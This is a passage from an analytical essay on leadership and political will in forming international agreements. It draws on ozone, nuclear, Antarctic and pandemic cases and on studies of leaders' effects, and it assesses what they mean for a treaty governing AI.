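The finding on enforcement also has a weakness, because governments do not assign penalties to treaties at random. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries keep most of their agreements because the agreements require little more than the countries would have done anyway, and that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. Their argument supports penalties for a demanding AI treaty, but it also implies that governments will be reluctant to sign such a treaty. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

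### Power, brokering and ideas

Someone still has to persuade the first few governments to accept a penalty. The political scientist Oran Young studied who does this. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, calls leadership "critical but poorly understood" and distinguishes three kinds:

- *Structural leaders* speak for a powerful party, usually a state, and turn its resources into bargaining pressure. They can offer money or threaten to close a market.
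- *Entrepreneurial leaders* broker agreements. They frame the issue, invent compromises and put together a deal that each side can accept.
- *Intellectual leaders* supply the ideas that shape how negotiators understand the problem and its possible solutions.

Young argues that much of the work of creating an institution involves interaction between these kinds of leadership. One person can provide several kinds, but in these cases they usually came from different people.

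Mostafa Tolba was an entrepreneurial leader on ozone, holding private meetings and offering compromise texts. The American negotiators were structural leaders because they represented the largest user of CFCs, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland were intellectual leaders.

Frank Aiken led mainly by proposing the exchange of promises at the centre of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by pressing for it persistently in the General Assembly. Ireland lacked the power to pressure other states, so structural leadership had to come from the United States and the Soviet Union.

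Bernard Baruch, by contrast, represented the only country with atomic bombs and had an unusually detailed scheme from Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants, but he was a poor broker. He made the veto a public test of principle, and no neutral figure like Tolba mediated between the American and Soviet governments. The plan's failure fits Young's typology, but Stalin's determination to build a bomb could also explain it, so the case cannot show whether leadership or Soviet aims mattered more.

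Gordon Brown brokered the London summit's financial package. He also represented one of the world's main financial centres, which gave him some structural power. He needed little intellectual leadership to create the Financial Stability Board, because governments could enlarge an existing forum.

Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre are also entrepreneurial leaders, and they gathered signatures quickly. Yoshua Bengio and the UN panel supplied much of the analysis. Structural leadership was missing because neither Finland nor Norway is home to a leading AI developer, and the United States and China stayed away.

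The typology describes well what a negotiation lacked, but it is easier to apply after the result is known. A fairer test would compare a failure and a success on the same question, such as the rival claims to Antarctica. In 1948 the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero suggested freezing the claims, but talks among the claimants failed. In 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower invited eleven other governments to negotiate, and the American diplomat Paul Daniels guided them through about sixty preparatory meetings. The treaty of 1959 froze the claims, much as Escudero had proposed.

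The idea was available in both attempts, but strong brokering and American pressure came only in the second, which supports Young's account of leadership. By the second attempt, however, twelve countries had also done research together in Antarctica in 1957 and 1958, and the Soviet Union had stations there, which gave the United States a new reason to settle. The comparison makes leadership a more plausible cause of the agreement, but it can't separate the effect of leadership from the effects of these other changes.

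### What leaders' deaths can show

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Jones and Olken isolated the effect of national leaders on a different outcome, economic growth. Most changes of leader are a poor test, because a recession may itself bring a government down. They therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy.

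For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country. The changes varied about 31 percent more than normal. Chance would produce a result like this about 6 percent of the time by one of their tests and about 2 percent by the other. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual, as expected if the deaths caused the changes.

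Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 percent a year. Growth did not rise on average after the 57 leaders' deaths, because some good leaders died as well as some bad ones.

The effect on growth came from autocracies, where the estimate for 29 leaders was 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter most where other institutions are weak.

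The study provides little evidence about treaties, so it doesn't show that Stalin mattered more than Truman in 1946. It found strong evidence that leaders affect monetary policy, but no persuasive evidence that they affect trade or security policy. It could have missed such effects, because it had tariff data for only 16 of the leaders' deaths and wars are too rare for a sample of this size to reveal much. A treaty also depends on several governments at once, whereas growth is measured one country at a time.

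In a second study in 2009, the same economists compared assassination attempts since 1875 that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy about 13 percentage points more likely, and assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. The finding on conflict is more relevant to security, but neither study covers agreements between states.

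The Soviet Union's change of leaders in the 1980s suggests that who holds office can affect international cooperation. Three elderly leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded the last of them. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, but in 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that let Americans inspect Soviet missile bases. An older colleague with the same arsenal and the same rivals might well have refused. Although the timing of the deaths was chance, the choice of Gorbachev was not random, because the party leadership chose him while the economy was stagnating. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme continued under him.

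Leaders of democracies may have more influence on diplomacy than on economic growth, since presidents do not need a legislature's approval to refuse to negotiate. George W. Bush rejected the biological weapons protocol that Bill Clinton had supported, and Donald Trump refused the kind of AI declaration that Joe Biden had signed. But these changes followed elections, so they also reflect what voters and parties wanted.

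Even if leaders matter, it may be hard to know in advance which ones will be good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) estimated how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to economic growth, and few of the estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero.

### The call for long-view leadership

Some former leaders have asked their successors to behave differently. On 15 February 2024, The Elders (2024), a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen founded by Nelson Mandela, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute. It named four threats: climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reports that more than 130 people, including Gordon Brown, signed at the launch. The letter has since gathered 2,672 signatures.

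The letter says current leaders lack "wisdom and urgency". It defines long-view leadership as having the determination to solve intractable problems rather than just manage them, basing decisions on scientific evidence, and having the humility to listen to everyone affected. The signatories asked governments to finance the move to clean energy, restart nuclear arms talks, conclude a fair pandemic treaty and begin building global governance of AI.

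Progress on these requests has been mixed. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States, and the UN has created its AI panel, but New START has expired. Governments were already negotiating on pandemics before February 2024, so the letter deserves little credit for the agreement.

The Elders' diagnosis is sound but incomplete. A precaution that costs 3 this year and saves 1 in every later year pays for itself after three years, but a leader who expects to leave office in two has little to gain from it. Asking leaders to be wise does not change that calculation, and it does not help a far-sighted leader whose rivals go ahead without the precaution. The Elders also say that durable agreements need transparency and accountability, which comes closer to institutional design. Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that transparency and accountability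 are not enough without enforcement.

### Whether political will can be created

Participants in failed talks often blame a lack of political will, a phrase that many scholars of international relations think explains nothing. In their view, states agree when powerful governments have a common interest, and leaders mostly ratify the result. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, an essay by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, presents Susan Strange's version of this argument, that talk of international "regimes" hides the underlying economic and power relationships. Krasner thought hers was probably the most common position in the field.

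The nuclear cases support Strange's argument. The superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty when both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and campaigning has not brought any nuclear-armed state into the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol is less of an exception than it looks, because the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had.

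But interests do not always determine what a government does. In 1987 officials in Washington disagreed about what was good for the United States, and Reagan had to choose between their positions. American interests in AI changed little between Biden's last months and Trump's first, while American policy changed a great deal. Defenders of the interest view can reply that different companies and voters had gained influence. That may be right, but if every change of policy counts as a change of interest, no evidence could disprove the theory.

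Campaigners usually believe that coalitions can create political will. Together First's 2019 report *How to save the world*, by former UN official Sam Daws, argues that political will "is not a fixed constant" and that groups of charities, governments, business leaders and international civil servants can change what politicians gain by acting. Daws thinks the world already has plenty of credible plans for most catastrophic risks, but that conflicts over interests, money and priorities delay them. He writes that reform proposals without a path to adoption "will stay on the shelf".

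Together First has a stake in the answer because it exists to run such campaigns, but the ozone case supports Daws. Consumers, campaigners and the Senate all made limits on CFCs more likely, which changed what was profitable for DuPont. ICAN was just as skilful and won a treaty, but it could not make nuclear weapons less valuable to the countries that have them. A coalition therefore seems to need some leverage over the people who must change, not only a majority that agrees with it.

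Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen reached a similar conclusion in their 2015 study of global health treaties. They thought such treaties need incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups that keep up the pressure. These conditions combine the rival views, but a treaty that meets all three is very hard to get.

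In a September 2026 post, Trump claimed that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and added that the United States has one "in spades", the Associated Press reports. There is a serious argument for this view. Most leading developers are American, so the president can reach them directly. In June his administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models, far faster than any treaty could have. Unlike an international official, a president also answers to voters, and no other country can veto the president's orders.

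The argument is weakest on dangers that begin abroad. An American president cannot order a Chinese laboratory to stop, and a strong Chinese leader could reason in the same way about his own country. Relying on one leader also makes safety depend on who that leader is. Jones and Olken found that leaders have the largest effects, good and bad, where they face few constraints, and Easterly and Pennings found that good leaders are hard to tell from bad ones. A successor could also drop Trump's precautions as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

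Trump has also accepted that he needs some help from abroad. Even a strong president needs the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, because its purpose is to tell each leader about accidents that only the other government can see.
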